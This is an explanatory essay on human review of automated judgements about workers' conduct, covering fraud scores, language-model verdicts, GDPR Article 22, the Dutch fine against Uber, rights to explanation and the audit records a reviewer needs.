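# Human review of automated judgements about behaviour, and whether the machine's motives can be checked

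## What a machine's judgement about behaviour consists of

Automated decision-making is the use of software to reach conclusions about people that a clerk, manager or official would once have reached. Many of these conclusions concern conduct, as when a ride platform's software marks a driver as a probable fraudster or a warehouse's software rates a worker as slow. In such cases the software uses records of conduct to produce a behavioural assessment, which is a score, label, flag or written verdict about what a person did or is likely to do.

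An assessment of this kind usually goes beyond what the records establish. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority confirmed a fine of €825 million against Uber over automated suspensions of drivers. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that Uber had suspended some drivers whom its systems flagged for taking needless detours to inflate fares. Location data can establish that a car travelled eleven kilometres when nine would have been enough. The driver's financial motive is an inference, and the location log doesn't record whether a passenger requested the route or the driver missed a turn.

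People who lose their income this way can often ask for a human to review the case. The reviewer has to find out what the software's judgement depended on and whether it was right. A harder question is what the software was in effect aiming at. A reviewer can ask a human accuser what he saw and whether he holds a grudge, whereas software leaves records, numbers and sometimes written explanations. How far these can substitute for such answers depends first on the kind of system that produced them.

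### Fixed rules, learned scores and written verdicts

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down in advance, such as one that flags anyone who arrives late three times in a month. The judgement happens when somebody chooses the number three, and after that the software only counts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, takes much the same view in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. When the system rejects a card, the decision belongs to the people who drew up the list. A reviewer can inspect nearly everything about a fixed rule, including its text, the date it came into use and the records it counted. The person who set the rule may also be available to explain why they chose three.

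The rule "Suspend any driver with detours on more than 15% of trips" resembles the card rule, but the software has to classify trips as detours before it can count them, probably by comparing each trip with the route a mapping program would have chosen. Somebody set a tolerance for that comparison, and it may suit a grid of city streets better than a town with one bridge. The ICO uses the word "decision" only for outputs that involve some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and a rule like this may or may not meet that definition. A reviewer therefore needs to see how a detour is defined as well as the rule itself.

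Developers build a learned score by collecting past cases with known outcomes, such as whether staff eventually closed a driver's account for fraud. A training program then adjusts numerical weights until the scores match those outcomes as closely as possible, so nobody writes the rule. The finished model turns a new person's records into a number, and the operator acts when the number passes a threshold. A lettings platform described in the ICO's guidance could well work like this. Its system analyses a person's letting history, ratings from past landlords, payment behaviour and unspecified "behavioural signals", then allows or blocks the lease. The ICO counts this as a decision because the system judges the person to be a higher or lower risk.

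A machine's judgement about behaviour is hard to locate in a single step. Training produced the weights, but people chose which outcome to predict, which records to use and where to set the threshold. Changing any of these choices can change the result for a driver whose conduct is the same. The judgement also doesn't have to involve a threshold. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the roles people play around running AI systems, cites the *SCHUFA* ruling, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision.

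A reviewer of a learned score can in principle inspect the inputs, the model version, the score, the threshold and the weights. If the model has ten inputs and one weight for each, the weights show how much each input counts. If it has millions of weights, looking at them explains little, because no single weight stands for "detours", and specialists have to estimate the influence of each input indirectly. Access is another obstacle. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that drivers for Ola, another ride platform, went to court in the Netherlands for information including the company's "fraud probability score". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the same court, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, found in litigation against Uber that trade secrets cannot justify withholding information relevant to explaining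 algorithmic decisions.

The third arrangement gives the whole file to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The operator supplies an instruction (assess whether this driver manipulated fares, and give reasons) along with trip logs, complaints and messages, and the model writes a verdict in ordinary prose. It produces the verdict one word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment from all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The judgement lies somewhere in the computation that makes "the driver manipulated fares" a likelier continuation than "the file does not support the complaint", and the designer cannot point to a separate step that determines guilt.

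A reviewer of a written verdict can inspect the instruction, the file, the model version, the settings that control how randomly the program picks words, and the output text. These are easier to read than a table of weights, but that can mislead the reviewer, because the written reasons come from the same process as the verdict and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe what determined it. If the settings allow some randomness, the same file can produce a different verdict on a second run, so a stored answer is only one sample of what the system might have produced. An operator that rents the model from another company usually has no access to the weights.

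Deployed systems may combine all three. A language model might turn complaints into a severity rating, a learned score might use that rating as one of its inputs, and a fixed rule might suspend everyone whose score is above a cut-off. An error can enter at any stage and look normal by the last one.

### Grounds, stated reasons, justification and motive

Suppose a warehouse company uses a machine-learning model to score employees for time fraud, and the model flags one of them. On four mornings she did swipe in a friend who was still at home, but the model had no data on card swipes. Her score crossed the threshold because she lives far from the warehouse, and the workers managers had caught in earlier years happened to live far away too. The company's letter to her cites "irregular attendance patterns". Some days later, a supervisor finds camera footage of her at the reader with two cards.

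The *grounds* of a judgement are the inputs and the rule it actually depended on. Here the decisive ground was her home address and the weight that training gave it, though her address has no bearing on whether she is honest. The *stated reasons* are those that the operator, or text from the system itself, gives for the judgement. "Irregular attendance patterns" is a stated reason, and it is false, though possibly nobody lied; an HR officer may have picked the phrase from a menu. The *justification* is the facts that would support the judgement regardless of what produced it. In her case, that is the footage.

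The system's *motive* is what its computation is directed at, which may be the target its developers trained it on, or a substitute or goal it learned instead. The word applies to the software, never to the person accused, and does not imply feelings. Whether a model has anything that deserves the word is disputed. The company wanted to find time fraud, but it trained the model on whether managers had caught a worker. This is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest. A model that matches this target using home addresses has, in effect, learned to find people who resemble those managers caught.

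We separate these four because they support different conclusions. The footage may well justify disciplining this employee, but it doesn't justify accusing the next person on the list, who lives just as far away and has never used anyone else's card. A reviewer who sees the footage and writes "system correct" has confirmed the accusation but learned nothing about how the system reached it. Conversely, someone who discovers that the system relied on the address might throw the case out, although the evidence against the employee is as good as it was before. A judgement based on relevant grounds can also be unjustified. A model that did use card swipes could accuse an innocent worker because the card reader's clock ran slow.

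In practice, the stated reasons can contain very little information. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the Amsterdam litigation, describes the messages that four drivers received when Uber deactivated their accounts for "fraudulent activities". Only one message described the driver's behaviour. The other three just repeated the accusation, so those drivers had no stated reason to compare with the grounds for the decision.

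### Before the decision takes effect, or after

*Human involvement* means that a person takes part in making a decision before it takes effect. *Human intervention* means that a reviewer checks an automated decision afterwards and has the power to change it. In the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22C lists "human intervention" among the safeguards for the person affected.

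ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns organisations not to confuse human involvement with human intervention, and most of its examples depend on when a person looks at the case. An HR manager who looks through clocking-in data and then decides to issue a warning for lateness is involved in the decision. If a bank's software decides on a higher credit limit and a person looks at the case only when the customer objects, the decision is solely automated, however careful that later review is. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as involvement. Spot checks leave some decisions without any human involvement, and they do not count as intervention because the person affected did not ask for them.

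Baum and Laux make a related distinction based on a person's causal role. They call a person a gate if the process requires their contribution, and a switch if they can stop or alter a process that would otherwise run by itself. Someone who must sign off on a decision is a gate even if they never read the file, while staff who have an hour to veto a suspension before it takes effect are switches.

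The two distinctions do not match exactly. The veto hour comes at the right time to count as involvement, but if no one opened the file, no person's judgement went into the suspension. After the event, Baum and Laux recognise only a correction to the system's future behaviour, whereas a reviewer who answers a driver's complaint can reverse the decision itself. They also caution that a person's position in the process does not determine whether that person thinks independently, and describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has been shaped by the warning system she oversees. Similarly, a fraud reviewer who learned the job from years of the platform's flags may overturn some of them while still judging every driver by the model's criteria.

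Regulators do not always use these terms. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart on the Uber case, and CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", which means involvement in the sense given above. The distinction also helps explain part of the dispute between Uber and the authorities. According to Sterling, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it closed no such account permanently without human review. The Dutch authority objects to drivers losing their income from one moment to the next with no human involved. Both claims can be true if the software suspended accounts first and a person looked at them later. The two sides disagree on the facts about drivers with low customer ratings. The authority found that a computer sometimes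 closed their accounts permanently, while Uber, which is appealing, denies ever having automated permanent closures.

### A driver with a score of 0.83

In a hypothetical case, a ride platform computes a fraud score between 0 and 1 for each driver and suspends anyone who scores 0.80 or more. A reviewer looks at the file only if the driver asks.

The model has three inputs: the share of trips with a detour, the share of trips the driver cancelled, and the share of trips at night. It adds these up in log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so that zero means an even chance and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An average driver has detours on 6% of trips, cancels 5% and makes 20% at night. The log-odds for that driver are −3.0, a score of about 0.05. For anyone above those averages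 the formula, in percentage points, is:

log-odds = −3.0 + 0.25 × (detours − 6) + 0.10 × (cancellations − 5) + 0.02 × (night trips − 20)

| Input | Average driver | This driver | Log-odds per point | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detours | 6% | 18% | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Cancellations | 5% | 15% | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Night trips | 20% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The three additions total 4.6, which brings the log-odds to 1.6. This converts to a score of 1 / (1 + e^−1.6) = 0.83. The threshold is 0.80, or log-odds of about 1.39, so the driver's score is slightly above it and the platform suspends the account.

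At best, a score of 0.83 means that about 83 in 100 drivers with that score would carry whatever label the platform used for fraud when it trained the model. The label might record proven fraud, or only that somebody once closed the account, so the score can't be read as an 83% chance that this driver cheated.

Real systems are rarely this simple. They may use hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one often depends on another. For example, a cancellation may count for more at an airport than in a suburb. Operators also retrain their models, so last month's weights may no longer apply. The small model is still useful because its three inputs, three weights, starting value and threshold are all known. Anyone with a calculator can use it to check whether a proposed method for explaining scores gives the right answer, which is impossible where the right answer is unknown. But the formula doesn't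 show whether the detours were dishonest, why training gave night work any weight, or what earlier drivers had done to be labelled "fraud".

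## What the law requires a human reviewer to be able to do

Whether a person must review the case of the driver who scored 0.83 depends largely on where the driver works. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing access to the platform that supplies your income clearly qualifies. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

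Article 22 doesn't specify what the reviewer must see or what would justify overturning the machine's decision. Courts and regulators have filled part of this gap since 2023, mostly by deciding what the person judged is entitled to know. Reviewers benefit indirectly, because a company that has to explain a score to a driver needs an employee who understands it.

### Which decisions the rules cover

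A company can try to avoid Article 22 by arguing that its software only produced a number and somebody else made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. One applicant, turned down by a bank, asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, since the bank doesn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision.

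The same reasoning probably applies to scores for conduct. Suppose a ride platform buys fraud scores from a supplier, and a platform employee confirms each suspension. If the employee almost always follows the score, the supplier may be the legal decision-maker, even though it has no dealings with the driver.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision, and Article 22B restricts such decisions when they rely on sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. For other personal data, a company no longer needs one of the three European exceptions, but it must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. The Act therefore moves some of the protection from limits on making the decision to review afterwards, so the quality of that review matters more. Article 22D lets ministers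 add to the rules by regulation.

California's privacy agency completed rules in 2025 that companies must comply with by 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as hiring, suspension and dismissal. Adding a human reviewer exempts a system only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every flag would fail at least the second condition.

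### What the person judged is entitled to see

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and to be told what consequences to expect. It was unclear for years how detailed that information had to be. The Court of Justice gave its fullest answer in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her not creditworthy enough.

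The court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complicated formula or a description of every step in the computation would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

For the driver who scored 0.83, an answer of this kind would be that if 17% of trips had included detours instead of 18%, the score would have been 0.79 and the account would have stayed open. If the platform has 100 trips on file, the driver now knows that showing that a closed road caused one of the 18 detours would bring the score below the threshold. The reviewer also knows which evidence to check first. The log-odds formula contains the same information, but neither of them could easily work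 it out from there.

An explanation has to describe the grounds on which the decision was actually made. A plausible account of why somebody might have made it isn't enough. The warehouse company's phrase "irregular attendance patterns" would fail this test because the model had relied on the employee's home address, but the employee cannot tell that from the letter.

Companies often reply that explaining a decision would expose a trade secret. Under the same ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access, case by case. National law may not exclude access as a general rule when a trade secret is involved. A judge may therefore see material that the person affected by the decision never sees. The ruling doesn't settle what the company's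 own reviewer gets to see. If the model comes from an outside supplier, that reviewer could know less about it than the judge.

Draft guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, is more specific about what an explanation should contain. The ICO wants organisations to explain the specific outcome, not repeat the general description of the system in their privacy notice. The explanation should cover which factors contributed, whether the organisation used profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics) and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. For an automated loan decision, the person might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The period matters because a driver whose detours all fell during three weeks of roadworks can use that to answer an accusation only if the platform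 discloses the dates.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even where a human took the decision, as long as the person used the system's output and the effects are serious enough. The organisation must explain the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. That sounds weaker than a duty to explain the procedure actually applied, because an employer could accurately describe the main elements of a dismissal while knowing very little about how the model produced its score.

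How much an organisation can explain also depends on the model. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding right to explanation and automated decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* gives a decision tree for loans as an example of an explainable system. The tree sorts applicants through questions about income, employment and credit history, so anyone can trace the path that led to a refusal. For language models and other complex systems, the article describes methods applied after the fact, which offer some insight without revealing the model's internal structure. The legal duty still applies in full when the model is harder to explain, and the Dutch authority has taken a firmer position on this than most regulators.

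In California, a person will be able to ask a company for its purpose in using the technology, information about the technology's logic and an explanation of how the output was used in the decision. Colorado's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Their first version, which legislators passed in 2024 and have since revised, provided for a statement of the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

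### What the reviewer has to be able to do

The British statute requires an organisation to "enable the data subject to obtain human intervention" but does not specify what powers, skills or information the reviewer needs. The regulator, the ICO, covers these in guidance that was still labelled a draft in June 2026. The ICO treats the power to change the decision as a requirement, and most of the rest as things organisations "should" do. They should appoint someone qualified who understands the system's limitations and risks, including bias, and has the discretion to alter the outcome. They should give the reviewer all the relevant data and the original facts the system used, require the reviewer to consider any new evidence from the individual, and keep a record of how the review was done.

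The reference to original facts matters because the model's inputs may themselves be wrong. The platform's model took in one figure for detours, 18%. A reviewer who receives only that figure and the score can confirm little more than the arithmetic. With the routes and times of the trips, and the tolerance the software used to classify them, the reviewer can also check whether 18% was correct. The ICO also expects organisations to be able to verify the results of their automated decisions, and to use systems that produce an audit trail of the key decision points. If the system evaluated alternatives, staff should understand why it ranked them lower.

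Guidance of this kind assumes that the reviewer can be given an intelligible explanation of the system's judgement, but for a large learned model there is often no such explanation. Without one, the reviewer can still check the facts and form an independent view of the driver's conduct, but cannot confirm that the system judged the driver on a proper basis.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Other articles require such systems to log events automatically. These duties mostly serve human involvement, but a later reviewer can use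 the same controls and documentation. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

Platform workers will have more specific rights sooner. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), from a Dutch technology news site, points to the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states have until 2 December 2026 to turn into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must send a substantiated reply within two weeks. In Britain, an organisation has up to one month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex. For a worker whose income stopped on the day of the flag, the difference between two weeks and three months could easily matter more than the quality of the explanation.

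These reviews happen only if the person asks for them, except for the ones built into the decision itself. In a survey of 1,480 residents that the Dutch Data Protection Authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising.

### The Uber dispute

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases against Uber and Ola, in which drivers had requested information under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. In the case about closed accounts, Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated, because its staff had reviewed the suspected frauds, and that the drivers therefore had no right to an explanation of the logic behind them.

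The court found Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. It granted most of the requests but rejected one driver's. Under the court's reasoning, a company whose reviewers do no real reviewing owes the person judged the same explanation as if it had no reviewers. The company must also produce evidence of what its reviewers did, which is difficult if the only record is a click.

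A group of French drivers went to the regulators instead. According to CNIL, a human rights association called the Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a collective complaint for more than 170 drivers in 2020 and added to it the following year. The complaint went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It led to fines of €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU. The authority did not decide the part about automated decisions until August 2026, when it imposed a fine of €824,990,000.

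*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's data-protection authorities cooperate, lists two violations. Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers, contrary to Article 22, and did not tell drivers enough about this. The violations took place between 2018 and 2022, and the Dutch authority accepts that Uber has since stopped them. Uber temporarily deactivated drivers with low customer ratings and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low. It denies having automated the permanent closures.

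Some of the fraud suspicions concerned drivers' intentions. Besides needless detours, Sterling mentions drivers whom Uber's systems suspected of accepting trips they did not mean to complete. A log can't establish intention in either case, though a human reviewer could at least have asked the driver. The authority found a violation because no person was involved, so the decisions would have been unlawful even if every suspended driver had been cheating. The fine is therefore little evidence of how well the software judged conduct.

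Uber considers the fine disproportionate. It says that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it doesn't show how many people lost income. According to PPC Land (2026), the authority has not published a count of the drivers affected or divided the fine between the two violations. Uber also says, according to IO+, that the practices ended years ago and that its current policies include human review.

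The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the number of drivers. The maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025, and the authority set the fine at about 1.85% of that. Sterling reports that it would be the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

It is uncertain whether Uber will ever pay the fine. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board recorded that there was no final court decision on Uber's appeal. Uber is also contesting its 2023 and 2024 fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. If the appeal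 considers permanent deactivations, the most useful evidence would be records of what Uber's staff looked at before an account closed, and when. The 2023 case suggests that a general description of a review policy won't be enough.

### The Dutch draft on the right to an explanation

Four months before the fine, the same authority published draft guidance on how organisations should explain automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of explanation. Organisations should always give a general explanation, usually before any decision, of the categories of data they may use and the overall weight of each factor. When somebody asks about their own case, the organisation should give a specific explanation that includes the personal data used as factors, the weight each factor had in that decision,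 any intermediate steps such as scores or categories, and how the data relate to the outcome.

The driver would then receive roughly the table from the worked example. The draft would also require plain language. For example, instead of a rejection letter that attributes a high score to "FEAT_1_V.0.1", it recommends one stating that the size of the requested loan had the most influence. It also adopts an Amsterdam court's objection to words such as "may", "could" and "possibly". This advice is sensible where the organisation knows what happened, but where it has only an estimate of what influenced the model, removing "possibly" makes the letter clearer and less accurate.

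The draft sorts models by how well people can explain them. Small sets of rules, small decision trees and simple regression models count as insightful, because a person can follow the steps from input to output. PPC Land reproduces the authority's example, a formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. The formula is linear, the price always rises with floor area, and there are few interacting parts. The three-input fraud model is nearly as transparent once its score is expressed in log-odds. Larger rule sets, regressions with many variables and some machine-learning systems form a middle group, which organisations can make partly transparent with additional techniques.

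One such technique, feature attribution, divides a score among its inputs. Another, the counterfactual explanation, identifies a change in the inputs that would have altered the outcome. The authority accepts both but does not think they are enough by themselves. It cites an interdisciplinary study which concluded that no technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so organisations may have to add information about the context.

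For the remaining, opaque models, the authority sees no technique that sufficiently explains an automated decision. It does not propose to ban them outright, but an organisation that wants to use one must first establish whether it can meet its duty to explain. If the authority is right about the techniques, it's hard to see how any organisation could, so the draft comes close to excluding opaque models from solely automated decisions with serious effects. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems for screening airline passengers, partly because of a similar concern about opacity.

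The authority's draft has a separate section on language models. The authority had noticed their spread into workplace software, as it explained in CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the notice for a workshop it held at a data-protection conference in May 2026. The draft rejects the shortcut of asking the model why it reached its verdict. If someone asks for the square root of 9, a language model may answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not describe how the system produced it. In the terms used here, it is a justification, and the GDPR entitles the person to the grounds. The draft argues that a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training, and cites a 2024 academic paper for the conclusion that language models cannot explain themselves.

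The square-root example supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. It shows that an explanation can be correct and convincing without describing the process that produced the answer. It doesn't show that a model's written reasons never match what influenced its verdict, and researchers can measure how often they do. The narrower conclusion may be enough for a regulator, because a company that cannot tell a matching explanation from a mismatched one has no basis for presenting either to a driver as the logic involved.

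The draft follows the Court of Justice on secrecy. A company may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but it has to identify a concrete risk, explain as much as it can and tell the person that it has withheld something. Hogan Lovells gives the example of a company that explains what its algorithm does even if it can't disclose the algorithm. Gaming is a real problem for behavioural assessment. A fraudster who learns that the system tolerates detours on 17% of trips can stay below that limit, but an honest driver needs the same number to contest a suspension.

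The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026). The authority planned to publish the final guidance later that year. It had already issued separate guidance on arranging human review, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

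### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Much of this rests on Article 22, which the EU may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the new Article 22 would list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, rather than set out an individual's right. It would also state explicitly that a company can leave a decision to software even if a human could have taken it. A companion proposal that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties became law in July 2026, but the amendment to Article 22 was still only a proposal when the authority announced Uber's fine. The Dutch government had objected in late 2025 that parts of the package go beyond streamlining and threaten core principles of data protection.

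PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the new text. This is plausible for the first violation, since Uber could have argued more easily that automated suspensions were necessary to perform its contracts with drivers. The failure to inform drivers would remain a separate violation. The Commission's text keeps the right to human intervention after the decision. If the text passes, companies will probably involve fewer people before the decision, and the reviewer who answers complaints will more often be the first person to look at the case.

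### Whether any of these rules asks about motive

The rules mainly call for grounds, meaning the data, the factors and their weight, and the procedure that connected them to the result. Some also call for stated reasons, which the Platform Work Directive requires in writing. The Dutch draft comes closest to covering motive. It interprets "logic" broadly, and according to Hogan Lovells the explanation should include the objective that the algorithm pursues. California's rules similarly cover a company's purpose in using the technology.

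The warehouse in the earlier example could answer such a question by writing that its system exists to detect time fraud, which is true but gives the employee almost no information. It could also disclose that developers trained the model to predict which workers managers would catch. This second answer is much more useful because it reveals the proxy for fraud, and a reviewer can confirm it from the training records. The Dutch phrase, at least as the law firm reports it, does not clearly require the second answer. Neither answer would reveal that the model had learned to rely on home addresses, which the company may not know itself.

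The law may not need to go further. The Dutch draft describes how an automated system rejected a man's loan application in Finland. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Those grounds alone gave him a strong argument that the lender had discriminated, so he did not need to know the model's goal. Most people who contest a decision likewise want it reversed, and a wrong fact or an improper factor is enough for that.

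The argument is weaker for the reviewer, who also has to handle later cases. Suppose the warehouse reviewer learns that the home address was decisive for one employee and clears her. The unchanged model will go on flagging people who live far away until somebody works out which pattern it has learned. The British guidance comes closest to addressing this problem. It calls for reviewers who understand a system's limitations and biases, but it does not explain how a reviewer could discover a bias that the developers missed.

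## Reconstructing the decision from its records

A reviewer who wants to know how software reached a judgement can start by running the stored model again on the stored inputs. If the result matches the recorded score, the reviewer knows what the score depended on. If it doesn't, something in the file is wrong or missing, and the operator has to find out what before anyone relies on the score.

### Running the decision again

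The 18% in the driver's file came from 200 trips, 36 of which the software had marked as detours. The reviewer first fetches the inputs as they stood when the platform suspended the account, including the routes and times of those trips. Today's figures aren't a substitute, because the driver may have completed more trips since and the company may have corrected its map. A reviewer who ran the model on corrected data would get a different score, and couldn't tell whether the original inputs had been wrong or the software had malfunctioned.

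The reviewer next identifies the model version and the threshold that applied to this driver at that moment. The date alone may not be enough, because companies often release a new version to some users before others. The reviewer then runs that version and compares its score with the stored one. Here both scores are 0.83, so the file is consistent with the suspension.

So far the reviewer has only confirmed the arithmetic. The last step is to check each input against the world. Suppose the city's roadworks register shows that a bridge was closed for nine days, and that 12 of the 36 detours went around it on those days. The software had compared these trips with a route that no driver could have taken. Without them, 24 of the 200 trips were detours, or 12%, and the calculation becomes:

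log-odds = −3.0 + 0.25 × (12 − 6) + 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.1

This converts to a score of 0.525, far below the threshold, so the suspension is overturned. Two well-documented trips around the bridge, rather than all 12, would have been enough, because a detour share of 17% would also have kept the account open. Removing the 12 trips from the total as well would make little difference, since 24 detours out of 188 trips would give a score of about 0.57.

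The correction shows that the platform's own rule, with accurate data, would not have suspended this driver, but it doesn't show that the other 24 detours were honest. The closure probably raised other drivers' scores too, and some of those drivers may never have asked for a review. The platform has their trips on file and can run their cases again.

### What the audit trail must hold

Reconstructing a decision depends on what somebody chose to store beforehand. The audit trail, which is the stored record of one decision, has to be longer for a language model than for a score.

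| What to store | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| **For any score** | |
| Input values and the raw records behind them | To repeat the calculation and check the 18% against actual trips |
| Definitions and outside data, such as the detour tolerance and the map version | To see why a trip counted as a detour |
| Model version, including the code that prepares the data | To run the right model |
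| Threshold and any rules applied after the score | To see why the score led to a suspension |
| Score, time and resulting action | To compare with the new run |
| What staff looked at, decided and wrote | To establish what any human check consisted of |
| **For a language model as well** | |
| The full prompt, including the operator's standing instructions | To give the model the same text |
| Retrieved documents, as text | To preserve sources that may change or disappear |
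| Sampling settings and random seed | To repeat the choice of words |
| Tool calls and their results | To preserve answers that other programs gave |
| The complete output, including discarded attempts | To see whether the operator picked one of several verdicts |
| Hardware, serving software and number format | To reproduce the same rounding |

Many systems search a database and add what they find to the prompt. The trail has to contain the retrieved text, because a link to a company policy is of little use if someone has since edited the policy. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, for example to look up the shortest route between two addresses. The trail also has to contain the result of the original call, because the same lookup may return a different route after a closed bridge reopens.

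*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends identifiers for the datasets and for each training run, so that engineers can reconstruct how the model itself was made. A reviewer won't need these to repeat the driver's score, but may need them to find out what the label "fraud" meant in the training data.

The version of a model that made a decision can easily go unrecorded. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of automated graders, the researchers addressed one model as "jev-latest" and did not log which version responded in their main runs. They did log it in a separate test on the same day, where all 2,250 responses came from version 1.13.0, so the main runs probably used that version too. A platform that failed to log the version two years ago probably couldn't make a good guess about which one it had used.

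### Logging duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's postponed duties include automatic logging for systems that assess workers. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the developer and operator monitor the system, but the listed purposes do not include answering an individual driver's complaint.

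According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the Act sets minimum log contents only for the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act gives developers of fraud scores no such list, and they could plausibly satisfy Article 12 with logs that don't allow anyone to repeat a decision.

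Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

Six months is short for a dispute over someone's livelihood. The French drivers waited about six years for a decision on Uber's automated suspensions. An operator that wants to be able to defend its suspensions should copy the whole file to separate storage whenever it suspends someone, and keep that copy until the deadline for a challenge has passed. This intrudes on privacy, because the file contains months of a person's movements, but keeping copies only for people the system has acted against limits the intrusion.

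### Showing that nobody changed the record

Even a complete log is stored on the computers of the company whose decision the driver is disputing. In their law-review article *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues (2017) warn that people can easily rewrite logs to describe events that never happened. Operators usually respond by restricting access to the logs or sending them to a separate system, which protects against a dishonest employee more than against a dishonest company.

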